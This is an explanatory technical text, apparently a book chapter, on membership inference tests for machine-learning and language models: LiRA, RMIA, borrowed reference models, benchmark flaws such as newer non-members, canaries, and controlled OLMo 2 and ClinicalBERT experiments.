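With the wider curves, training more reference models would not help much, because it would locate the two curves more precisely but they would still overlap. If the investigator sets the threshold so that only 1% of out-models fall below it, the test catches about 9% of in-models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it catches fewer than 2%. The test is limited in this example because the target's loss on x depends on the order of its training data and other random details of its one training run, as well as on whether x was included.

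### Using out-models only

For a text outside the pool, the investigator has to train new in-models that include it, whereas the existing models are all out-models for it already. Carlini and colleagues therefore also proposed an offline version of LiRA. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes it as needing less computation than the full version, called online LiRA, because it does not need the in-models' distribution.

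Rita and colleagues write the offline score as a tail probability:

Λ(x) = 1 − Φ((s(x) − μ) ÷ σ)

Here s(x) is the target's score, which is high when its loss is low, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that score across the out-models. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives the share of values below a given point. A small Λ suggests membership. In the worked example, Λ is 0.12 because 12% of out-models would have a loss of 2.88 or lower.

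This tail probability measures how unusual the target's loss would be for a non-member, which is different from the probability that the text was a non-member. It does not take into account whether the loss would be any more usual for a member, and for some difficult texts it would not be.

### Difficult non-members

He, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* that subtracting a reference score misclassifies some non-members as members, especially among examples with high losses. Losses tend to vary more between models on difficult examples than on easy ones, so a target model that never trained on a difficult example can easily have a much lower loss on it than the reference models do.

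In an invented example, a classifier memorizes its training data thoroughly. For one difficult picture, the out-models' losses have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the in-models' losses have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The target model's loss is 4.0.

| Method | Result | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 4.0, which is high | Non-member |
| Difference score | 2.0, which is large | Member |
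| Offline LiRA | Tail probability of 2.3% | Probably a member |
| Online LiRA | Ratio of about 1 to 4 million | Non-member |

The target's loss is low for an out-model, but a model trained on the picture would almost certainly have a much lower loss. Online LiRA handles this case correctly because it includes the in-models. The raw loss also gives the right answer, and He and colleagues base their remedy on it. Their method, RAPID, uses both the original and calibrated scores so that calibration no longer discards the information in a high loss.

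Earlier results on CIFAR-10 support the argument, since all the pictures in the 1% with the highest losses were non-members. It is less clear whether the remedy would help with language models. A language model trained for a single pass over its data still has a high loss on difficult members, so a high loss is weak evidence against membership.

### RMIA and the comparison with other texts

LiRA needs enough models to estimate a standard deviation for every text. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri designed RMIA, the robust membership inference attack of 2024, to work with as few as one or two reference models. It estimates only an average for each text, and compares the text with a sample of other texts. The first step is a quotient of probabilities:

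α(x) = target's probability for x ÷ reference models' average probability for x

The logarithm of α is close to a difference score, except that α averages the reference models' probabilities rather than their losses. RMIA then computes α for each text z in a sample from the same source, which serves as the population. The final score is the share of these texts for which α(x) ÷ α(z) is at least a constant γ.

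Suppose α(x) is 1.5, γ is 1, and the population has 10,000 texts. If 9,300 of them have an α of 1.5 or lower, the score is 0.93. An α of 1.5 alone may not indicate membership, because the target may simply be a somewhat better model than the references and have a high α on most texts. Comparing x with the population corrects for that.

The comparison turns α into something like a percentile, which helps in choosing a threshold, but it does not correct for errors that differ from text to text. With γ fixed, a text with a higher α never scores lower than a text with a lower α, so the comparison does not change the ranking of texts, apart from ties.

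Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested RMIA with and without the population and found very similar AUCs. But tied scores mattered at low false-positive rates, because a population of 10,000 texts allows only about 10,000 different scores, too few to single out the top one in a million. Hayes and colleagues said the population size needs to be one divided by the lowest false-positive rate of interest. Raising the population to 300,000 texts improved the results at very low rates, but LiRA still did better without the extra comparisons.

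They also compared the two attacks on a model with 140 million parameters. With four in-models and four out-models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64 of each, RMIA had 0.658 and LiRA 0.678. RMIA was ahead from 4 in-models up to about 16, where the two were nearly equal. LiRA did better with only one or two in-models, even though RMIA was supposed to be most useful in that range. On a model with 10 million parameters, RMIA with only out-models beat LiRA with only out-models, both in AUC and at low false-positive rates. The better choice therefore depends on how many models the investigator can train and whether any of them can be trained on the text.

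### Thousands of GPT-2-style models

LiRA's best-known results are for image classifiers, which are usually trained on the same data many times. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier evaluations often exaggerated LiRA's effectiveness, for instance by attacking models that were overconfident on their training examples. They found that its success was closely related to the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on its training data. Large language models usually see each text only once or a few times, which keeps that ratio close to 1, so results from image classifiers are weak evidence of how well LiRA works on them.

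Most membership attacks on language models didn't use matched reference models because training them took too much compute, and in careful tests the attacks often did little better than guessing. Nobody knew whether this was because of poor baselines or because the signal was too small. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on C4, a large public collection of web text. For each experiment, they took a fixed pool of texts and trained each model on a random half of it. The largest pool held 100 million texts, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier similar studies.

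The first experiment varied the number of reference models. The target model had 140 million parameters and was trained on about 7 million texts. The counts below include only the in-models, and there were equally many out-models.

| Increase in in-models | Relative gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 13.3% |
| 8 to 64 | 7.6% |
| 128 to 256 | 0.2% |

Sampling theory predicts these diminishing returns. If the losses on a text have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 8 out-models is typically off by about 0.035, and the average of 64 by about 0.013. With more models than that, the error in the baseline is small compared with the chance variation in the target's own loss, which stays at 0.10 regardless of the number of reference models. The later experiments used 128 reference models.

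LiRA's performance also depended on what it measured. With 64 in-models, its AUC was 0.678 when it used the average loss of the text, but only 0.576 when it used averaged logits, the kind of quantity that works well for image classifiers.

The main experiment varied the size of the target model. Each model made a single pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends to make the best use of a given computing budget.

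| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 44 | 0.620 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

Every AUC is above 0.5, so a good enough baseline can detect the signal. But none reaches 0.7, even though the reference models shared the target's architecture, training procedure and source of data. An attack that uses the same losses with a poorer baseline should do no better on these models, and Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for such attacks.

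The researchers had expected roughly the same result at every size, since the training data grew in proportion to the model. They offer no firm explanation for the irregular pattern. The training procedure can change the AUC about as much as the size does, which is one reason not to read a trend into it. A 140-million-parameter model on a schedule of ten passes had an AUC of only 0.573 at the end of the first pass, compared with 0.678 for the same architecture on a schedule of one pass. Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap to the very different learning rates, which determine how much each batch of text changes the model. Results varied much less across four variants of the one-pass schedule, with AUCs between 0.660 and 0.676, and removing duplicate texts from C4 made no significant difference.

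### More passes and less data

Training on a text twice made it easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model in two ways, with the same total number of tokens. With a single pass over the whole dataset, LiRA's AUC was 0.620. With two passes over half of it, the AUC was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second. For the 140-million-parameter model on the ten-pass schedule, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

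The gain in AUC was of limited use for showing that a particular text was in the training data, because it came from thresholds at which the test also flags many non-members. At very low false-positive rates, the attack on the 44-million-parameter model identified a smaller share of members after the second pass than after the first, and the ten-pass model showed a similar reversal.

The amount of data per parameter also mattered. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the share of members that LiRA caught at a fixed false-positive rate rose steadily with model size. This experiment used 16 random seeds, so the trend is more reliable than the irregular pattern in the table. With the model fixed at 140 million parameters and datasets ranging from 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts, or roughly 3 tokens per parameter instead of the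 recommended 20. In much larger datasets, each text probably influences the model too little for LiRA to detect it reliably. The AUC also fell below 0.7 for the smallest datasets, perhaps because a model that has made one pass over 50,000 texts has hardly learned anything.

### Verdicts on single texts

An AUC describes a collection of texts, but an author usually wants to know about one. If the in-model and out-model curves had the same width and separation for every text, an AUC of 0.70 would mean that their means differed by about 0.74 standard deviations. Choosing the more probable hypothesis for a single text would then be right 64% of the time. In practice the curves vary between texts, so the verdict is more accurate than this for some texts and less accurate for many.

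Hayes and colleagues measured how often LiRA correctly identified each text in the training data when the random seed and the target model changed. For many texts, the rate was close to one half. The average standard deviation of these rates was 0.143, enough to move many texts across the threshold. The researchers conclude that many verdicts on single texts are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip, even when the AUC for the collection is clearly above chance. Someone who tested one such text on one released model would get a definite likelihood ratio, with no sign that another run of the same training procedure might have reversed the verdict.

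Texts from the last part of training were easier to detect than those from the beginning, which the model had partly forgotten. Longer texts were often easier to detect too, as were texts with distinctive vocabulary or many tokens that the model's vocabulary did not cover. Length may help because chance variation in the loss tends to average out over more tokens. The result for distinctive vocabulary fits the earlier finding that unusual documents have the highest counterfactual memorization.

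Many of the texts with the highest LiRA scores were not in the training data. For the 140-million-parameter model, 287 of the 1,000 top-scoring texts were non-members. A random selection of 1,000 would have included about 500 non-members, since half of the pool was in the training data.

The researchers also could not extract any of the 713 members with a meaningful probability. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. The highest probability for any text was about 0.7%, and for most it was below 10⁻⁴³. A text can have a strong membership signal even if the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Suppose that training on a text lowers its loss from 3.5 to 3.3 nats per token, and that the standard deviation is 0.05. The signal is then four standard deviations, which LiRA would easily detect, yet the probability of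 producing 50 tokens at that loss is about 10⁻⁷². By contrast, the model predicted the notices about stock options well, but they had almost no membership signal.

### Calibrating without new models

Few investigators have the compute to train hundreds of models for each model they want to test. Watson and colleagues proposed a baseline that takes less compute but needs access to the target's parameters. They continued training a copy of the target on other data, which made it partly forget its original training examples, and then used the copy as the reference model. On German Credit, this raised the AUC from 0.542 to 0.594, about half of the gain from a reference model trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the share was slightly higher.

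Rita and colleagues published a method in 2026 that requires no training of reference models, and tested it on image classifiers. It uses the offline LiRA formula, but replaces the out-models' scores on x with the target's own scores on many examples that resemble x but were not in the training data. The mean and standard deviation of these scores serve as μ and σ.

This works only if the target's score changes smoothly between similar examples, so that its score on a neighbor is close to the score an out-model would have on x. The neighbors must be neither too distant nor too close. A distant neighbor may be much easier or harder than x, while a very close one shows part of the memorization effect, because a model that has memorized a picture also does unusually well on near-copies of it.

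Suppose the target's score on a picture from its training data is 4.2. If suitable neighbors have a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the picture is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the tail probability is 0.4%. If the neighbors are nearly copies, their mean may rise to 3.0. The picture is then only one standard deviation above the mean, and the tail probability is 16%. The right distance to the neighbors differs from picture to picture, so Rita and colleagues do not look for a single best value.

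They obtain neighbors in two ways. They search a test set for the most similar pictures of the same class using CLIP, a model that represents pictures with similar content as nearby vectors. They also use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to partly blur the original picture with noise and reconstruct it. In one example, reconstructions at a strength of 0.45 had scores like those of in-models, while scores at 0.75 were closer to those of out-models.

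An auditor inside the company that trained the target model can also use a version saved early in training, when the model had learned general patterns but had not yet memorized many examples. Rita and colleagues compute the neighbors' scores on this early version and the score of x on the finished model. Even close neighbors are then safe to use, and the attack improved in all of their comparisons.

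The researchers tested three image datasets and three training methods, two of which protect privacy. They deliberately mislabeled 500 images and added each one to the training data of 32 of 64 models. The neighbor methods did substantially better than an earlier method for auditing a single model and closed much of the gap to attacks that use reference models.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. A model can usually predict a wrong label only by memorizing it, so the membership signal was much larger than it would be for an ordinary picture, let alone for a web page that a language model has seen once. For the generated neighbors, the researchers report the best result over a range of generator settings, and they also chose the early version of the model that revealed the most. An outsider who does not know which examples are members could not make those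 choices the same way.

Smoothness is also a stronger assumption for text than for pictures. Replacing one word can turn a common phrase into a very improbable one, so a text that differs only slightly from x may be much harder to predict. In 2023, Mattern and colleagues compared a language model's loss on a text with its loss on neighboring texts, and Hayes and colleagues count that method among the weaker attacks that don't use reference models.

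## Membership tests on released models, where no matched reference exists

Someone who suspects that a company trained its model on a particular text usually has only the finished model. Hayes and colleagues used matched reference models to get an upper bound for such tests, but an outsider can rarely train them. The outsider has to use another released model as the reference and hope that its loss on the text is close to what the target model's would have been without training on that text.

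Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, is convenient for testing how well this works. Its training set, the Pile, is public and draws on sources such as Wikipedia, the code-sharing site GitHub and arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. The Pile also has a test set from the same sources, which provides comparable non-members.

### Near-chance results on MIMIR

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, MIMIR, from these two sets. For each of seven sources, they sampled 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and kept at most the first 200 words of each. They dropped any non-member that shared more than 80% of its 13-word sequences with the training set.

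They compared five scores: the raw loss, the loss divided by the zlib length, the difference score with a reference model, the average loss over the least likely fifth of the tokens (Min-K%), and Mattern and colleagues' comparison with neighboring texts (the neighborhood attack). The table gives AUCs for the largest Pythia model.

| Source | Raw loss | zlib | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.579 |
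| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.582 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.559 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.555 |
| Hacker News (discussions) | 0.518 | 0.512 | 0.565 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.485 | 0.481 | 0.512 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.559 |

Outside GitHub, the reference score was the best of the five on every source, but its AUC never reached 0.6. Min-K% and the neighborhood attack stayed between 0.47 and 0.54. Membership was even harder to detect in smaller target models. On Wikipedia, the reference score's AUC was only 0.515 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia.

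Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Pythia made only about one pass over a very large dataset, so each text had little effect on the model. In tests on other models, which had trained on the same total number of tokens but in 1 to 14 passes, the attacks improved steadily with the number of passes. The second is that many non-members share text with the training set. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also occurred in the training set, as did 76.9% of those in a GitHub non-member.

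The high GitHub results are probably an artifact of the filter. Code repeats copyright notices and standard definitions so often that the 80% rule removed typical files and left unusual ones, which have a high loss whether or not the model trained on them. Unusual files also have a high loss under the reference model, so the reference-based score gained much less from the artifact.

The scores were also sensitive to small edits. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each member with a random one. The reference score flagged fewer than 1% of these edited members at a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members. An author whose manuscript differs slightly from the copy in the training data could therefore get a misleading negative result.

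### Borrowed references

A good reference for Pythia would be trained on the same kind of text but not the same texts. Few released models qualify, because developers collect their data from the same web. Duan and colleagues tried eight models as references, including GPT-2, LLaMA and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia that had been trained on the members. The table shows how this contaminated reference performed against target models of different sizes.

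| Target parameters | AUC on arXiv | AUC on Hacker News |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.472 | 0.466 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.484 | 0.483 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.528 | 0.527 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.554 | 0.542 |
| 12 billion | 0.581 | 0.561 |

We would expect this pattern if the score measured how much more the target had memorized than the reference. With two models of the same size, the signal cancels. A smaller target has memorized less than the reference, which pushes the AUC below 0.5. A much larger target has memorized more, so part of the signal remains. On arXiv, this contaminated model was the best of the eight references for the largest target. The small GPT-2 worked as a baseline for the largest GPT-2 for the same reason.

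The effect was stronger with SILO, a model trained for several passes over permissively licensed text that includes Hacker News discussions. With SILO as the reference, the AUC on Hacker News was 0.398 for the 160-million-parameter target and 0.453 for the largest. Members tended to score below non-members, probably because SILO had memorized them better than Pythia had.

The best reference overall was a 3-billion-parameter version of StableLM, which supplied the reference scores in the MIMIR table. This was surprising because its training data overlaps heavily with the Pile. Duan and colleagues suggest that its much larger dataset, of more than a trillion tokens, let it match Pythia's loss on non-members, while the largest Pythia models had overfitted some members.

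That success did not carry over to OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. On web pages, using StableLM as the reference gave an AUC of 0.41, compared with about 0.50 for the raw loss. Memorization by the target cannot explain this below-chance result. Relative to OLMo, StableLM must have predicted the members better than the non-members, either because it had trained on the members or because the two groups differed in some other way. An investigator who did not already know which pages were members would have seen no sign of the problem.

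### Non-members that are newer than the members

Other papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 for released models. They took members from before the training data cutoff and non-members from after it. This guarantees that the non-members were not in the training data, but the two groups also differ in topics and vocabulary.

Duan and colleagues showed how much this matters by keeping the Wikipedia members and replacing the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onward, more than three years later. The target was again the largest Pythia model.

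| Score | AUC, non-members from the Pile | AUC, newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The reference score rose the most, although it is meant to remove differences in difficulty. This is probably because StableLM's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. StableLM could predict names and terms from years that Pythia's data did not cover, so its loss on the new articles stayed comparatively low while Pythia's rose. The score was partly measuring how much newer StableLM's data was than Pythia's.

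A threshold chosen on such a benchmark produces far more false positives than intended. When Duan and colleagues set the reference score's threshold to flag 1% of the newer articles, it flagged 7.5% of the Pile's own non-members. A threshold set for 10% flagged 34.1% of them.

The reference model helped when non-members were unusual but no newer. When the researchers kept only non-member medical papers that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the Pile, the AUC rose from 0.506 to 0.780 for the raw loss, but only from 0.559 to 0.595 for the reference score. Unusual papers are hard for both models to predict, so subtracting the reference model's loss removes most of the effect. A borrowed reference corrects for difficulty that both models share, but introduces an error wherever only one of them has trained on relevant text.

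### Guessing membership without the model

A blind baseline, which guesses membership from the text alone, shows how much of a benchmark result could come from such differences. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports one for each of eight published benchmarks, and each did better than the best reported attack. The table shows five of the benchmarks. TPR and FPR stand for true-positive and false-positive rate.

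| Benchmark | Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages on events, before 2017 and from 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorized, and books from 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | The older and newer articles of Duan and colleagues | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv, all years | Papers up to February 2023, and papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
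| arXiv, adjacent months | Papers from February 2023, and papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, checking whether a passage mentioned any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. A classifier that used only which words occurred, not their order, identified 94.7% at the same false-positive rate. For the arXiv papers from all years, Das and colleagues guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later. This identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives.

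Narrowing the gap to one month made the groups much more alike, but some differences remained. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month. Matching the groups on average can also leave rare features that reveal which group an item belongs to. LAION-MI, a benchmark of captioned pictures, takes its non-members from foreign captions translated into English, keeping those that a classifier could not easily distinguish from members. A search for revealing words and characters still identified 8.9% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best attack.

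Most of these blind baselines learned from labeled members and non-members, which an attacker usually lacks. Their success therefore doesn't prove that the published attacks detected only dates and topics, but it means these benchmarks can't show that the attacks detected anything else.

The same mistake appears in newer benchmarks. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports that a blind classifier had an AUC of 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, slightly above the best attack, but only 0.577 on WikiMIA-hard, below the best attack's 0.640.

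### What would count as proof

Even a sound benchmark doesn't give the false-positive rate for a single text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a membership score can't prove a model was trained on an ordinary text, because outsiders can't sample from the null distribution by retraining the model without that text. They also reject the usual substitutes for retraining.

For the reasons above, newer texts fail as a substitute. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but they can support claims only about that short period. The stated cutoff may also be inaccurate, or the developer may have collected a source long before it, so even the supposed members could be missing from the training data.

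Another proposal compares a published text with its author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on no text from the books would still have a lower loss on the published version, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages that mention Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the books themselves were in the training data.

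The comparison becomes valid if the author draws the text at random and nobody reacts to the choice. A news site could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article. To test a model, the site would rank all one billion possible numbers by their loss. If the model never trained on the article, its ranking has nothing to do with the draw, so the chance that the true number is among the *k* lowest losses is at most:

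false-positive rate ≤ *k* ÷ number of candidates

If the true number is among the thousand lowest, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million. The calculation holds whatever losses the model assigns, so it doesn't require retraining the model or estimating how difficult the text is.

Zhang and colleagues accept this method, known as planting a canary, along with watermarking and extraction. In watermarking, the author uses a secret key to favor certain words and later tests whether the model's output favors them too. They accept extraction only if a short prompt yields a long passage that the model would almost never produce by chance.

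These methods leave most authors without a remedy. Canaries and watermarks must be in place before the developer collects the text, and extraction works only on text the model has memorized well. A text can show a strong membership signal without being memorized that well. The argument shows only that nobody can guarantee an error rate for membership scores on an ordinary text, so the scores may still carry information. The lack of a guarantee matters more in court than in research.

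### Non-members from later in the same training run

Research still needs comparable non-members, and MIMIR's may not be comparable enough. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MIMIR removes duplicates from the two groups in different ways. If a rare document occurs twice in the full collection and both copies fall into the training set, removing duplicates leaves one. If both fall into the test set, both remain, because MIMIR compares test documents only with the training set. The paper cites a finding that a classifier using only words reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some MIMIR splits.

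Their own benchmark, published in June 2026, uses models whose developers released the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. Texts the model processed before a checkpoint are members for that checkpoint, and texts it processed afterward are non-members. The two groups come from the same distribution because the developers removed duplicates from the whole collection and then shuffled it.

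For Pythia, Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint after 97,000 training steps, near the end of the first pass. Their blind baselines had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so the split appears to be clean. Six attacks on five sizes of Pythia did no better, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. Five attacks on OLMo with 7 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.521.

The attacks included zlib, whose AUC was 0.499 or 0.500 on every model, but none used a second model as a reference. The test also could not have detected a very weak signal, such as an AUC of 0.52, because the standard error was about 0.013 with 1,000 texts in each group.

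### Matched pairs in OLMo 2

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues avoided both problems in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026) by adding member documents to the training data themselves. The Allen Institute had trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens and then, in a final stage, on another 50 billion. It released the model from before that stage, the order of the data and the finished model. The researchers repeated the final stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents.

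These documents came in 7,814 pairs. In nearly all pairs, the two documents had the same type of source, similar lengths and similar losses under the model before this training stage. The researchers tossed a coin to choose which one went into the training data. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The researchers searched the earlier training data for overlaps of 40 words or more to check that these documents were new to the model. They inserted each chosen document once.

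The design allows a sound test of whether training on a document has any effect on average. If training had no effect, either document in a pair would be equally likely to gain more, and the coin tosses alone would determine the null distribution. Banaei and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' argument as one reason for assigning membership at random. The inserted document gained more in 85.4% of the pairs. Over all pairs, its gain exceeded the other document's by an average of 0.022 nats per token, 40 standard deviations from zero.

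The institute's own finished model is an almost perfect reference, since it differs from the target only in the replaced text and small technical details. The researchers compared it with two references an outsider might have. One was another run by the institute on the same data in a different order, and the other was the released model from before the final stage. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a model was trained on a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate.

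| Baseline | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw loss) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |
| zlib | 0.517 | 1.2% | – |
| Model from before the final stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Same data, different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Same data and order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The reference from the run with a different order was nearly as good as the best one, so an outsider would not need to match the random details of training. But that run used exactly the right data, which few outsiders could assemble. The earlier model is easy to obtain, but it had not trained on any of the final stage's 50 billion tokens. Its difference score therefore also includes that stage's effect on the loss for each kind of text.

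### Training on similar documents

Even with the best reference, the test identified only 3.8% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate. If half of the tested documents were members, 79% of the flagged documents would be members, but if only 0.2% were members, fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be.

One reason is that training on the inserted documents also made similar documents easier to predict. arXiv papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.042 nats per token, almost twice the 0.023 that an arXiv paper gained from itself being in the training data. StackExchange posts that neither model had trained on gained only 0.007. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, which probably explains much of the difference. A single threshold for all sources has to be high enough to exclude most of the arXiv non-members, so it misses many members from other sources.

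With a separate threshold for each source, the attack identified 16.5% of the members overall. The rate was 52.0% for StackExchange posts but only 5.5% for full arXiv papers. The average effect of training was about the same for both, but it varied much more between arXiv papers. Dividing each document's difference score by its estimated standard error, which accounts for how much the score varies from token to token, raised the overall rate to 31.4%. Setting these thresholds requires known non-members from the same source.

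For full-length arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, but scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. At that length, the main source of error was variation between documents, which scoring more tokens does not average out.

### Repetition, timing and later training

Documents inserted several times were much easier to detect. The average effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.726 for 32. The share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These rates are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

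The position of a document in the training order made little difference to how detectable it was at the end, even though the model partly forgot what it had seen. In saved copies of the model, documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates had a peak effect of 0.084 nats per token, of which 21% remained at the end. Those inserted after update 20,000 had a peak effect of only 0.022, but 82% of it remained, so both groups ended at about 0.018. The learning rate fell to zero over the stage, so early documents changed the model more, but their effects had more time to fade. A different learning rate schedule might not produce this balance.

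Banaei and colleagues then put the target and its reference through the institute's full procedure for turning the model into an assistant. About 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. A developer therefore can't rely on this training to remove the evidence.

### Testing a collection

The evidence was much stronger for groups of documents. With the best reference, comparing the average scores of ten members and ten non-members gave an AUC of 0.949, and using twenty of each gave 0.990. A publisher with a few dozen articles can therefore test for membership much more reliably than the author of one, if it has comparable non-members and a close reference.

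Without comparable non-members, testing a larger collection makes an error more likely. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts. Neither had been in the training data, but the test identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Chance differences between documents average out in a large group, but a difference in how training affected the two sources remains.

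## Fine-tuned models, with the starting model as the reference

Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on a smaller dataset, often a private one such as a hospital's records. Membership is easier to detect in a small dataset because training usually passes over the data several times and each text has more influence on the model. The starting model is often public, so an outsider can use it as the reference. It has the same architecture and vocabulary as the fine-tuned model and has usually never trained on the private texts.

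The difference score works considerably less well when the fine-tuning dataset is larger. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages and used the starting model as the reference. The score's AUC fell from 0.684 with 10,000 training passages to 0.595 with 250,000.

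### What the starting model leaves in

Fine-tuning also teaches the model about the domain, such as its vocabulary, layout and usual subjects. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a public model on some of its patient notes and gets these losses, which are invented for this example.

| Text | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in the training data | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
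| Unseen note from the same hospital | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Unseen newspaper article | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Only 0.2 of the training note's 0.8 comes from membership. The other 0.6 comes from reference mismatch, because a comparable model fine-tuned on the hospital's other notes would have a loss of 2.4 on this note, compared with the starting model's 3.0. A threshold of 0.4 would separate the training note from the newspaper article, but it would also flag the unseen note.

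The ranking of the hospital's notes would still be correct if the mismatch were always 0.6, but it varies. A routine note full of the hospital's standard abbreviations might gain 0.9 without being in the training data. An unusual note that was in the training data might gain 0.3 from the domain and 0.2 from membership, for a total of 0.5, and rank below the routine one. A reference fine-tuned on other notes from the hospital would correct this, but an outsider rarely has such notes.

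The domain effect can be small. Ilić and colleagues likewise split the change in each token's log-probability into memorization and generalization from other texts. They grouped texts by difficulty and looked at tokens that the fine-tuned model failed to predict. In every group, the log-probability of these tokens rose by an average of about 0.3 for members and at most about 0.04 for non-members. General adaptation therefore contributed little to the average increase, although it could still matter for individual texts.

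### ClinicalBERT and the medical reference

Reference models had an early success with a fine-tuned language model called ClinicalBERT, a version of Google's BERT trained on hospital notes. Earlier studies that used only the target's loss were inconclusive or found that models of this type memorized very little. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a reference model would change that conclusion.

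BERT predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so it does not directly give the probability of a whole text. The researchers hid a random 15% of the tokens, added up the negative log-probabilities of the hidden tokens, and averaged the result over several random choices. They treated this average as an energy E(x), with the probability of the text equal to e^(−E(x)) ÷ Z. Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for every text under a given model. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore:

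log ratio = E_reference(x) − E_target(x) + constant

The constant does not affect the ranking, so the researchers could leave it out.

ClinicalBERT's training data came from MIMIC-III, a collection of about 1.2 million records from 46,520 patients. The non-members were notes from the same collection that the model had not trained on. The main reference was PubMedBERT, which had trained on medical publications but not on these records. A second reference was the general version of BERT.

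| Baseline | AUC | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw loss) | 0.662 | 15.6% |
| General BERT | 0.883 | 71.5% |
| PubMedBERT | 0.900 | 79.2% |

Replacing PubMedBERT with general BERT lowered the share of members identified by about 8 percentage points. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this drop to the difference in domain, since a model unfamiliar with medical text is worse at distinguishing easy notes from difficult ones. General BERT still provided most of the improvement over the raw loss.

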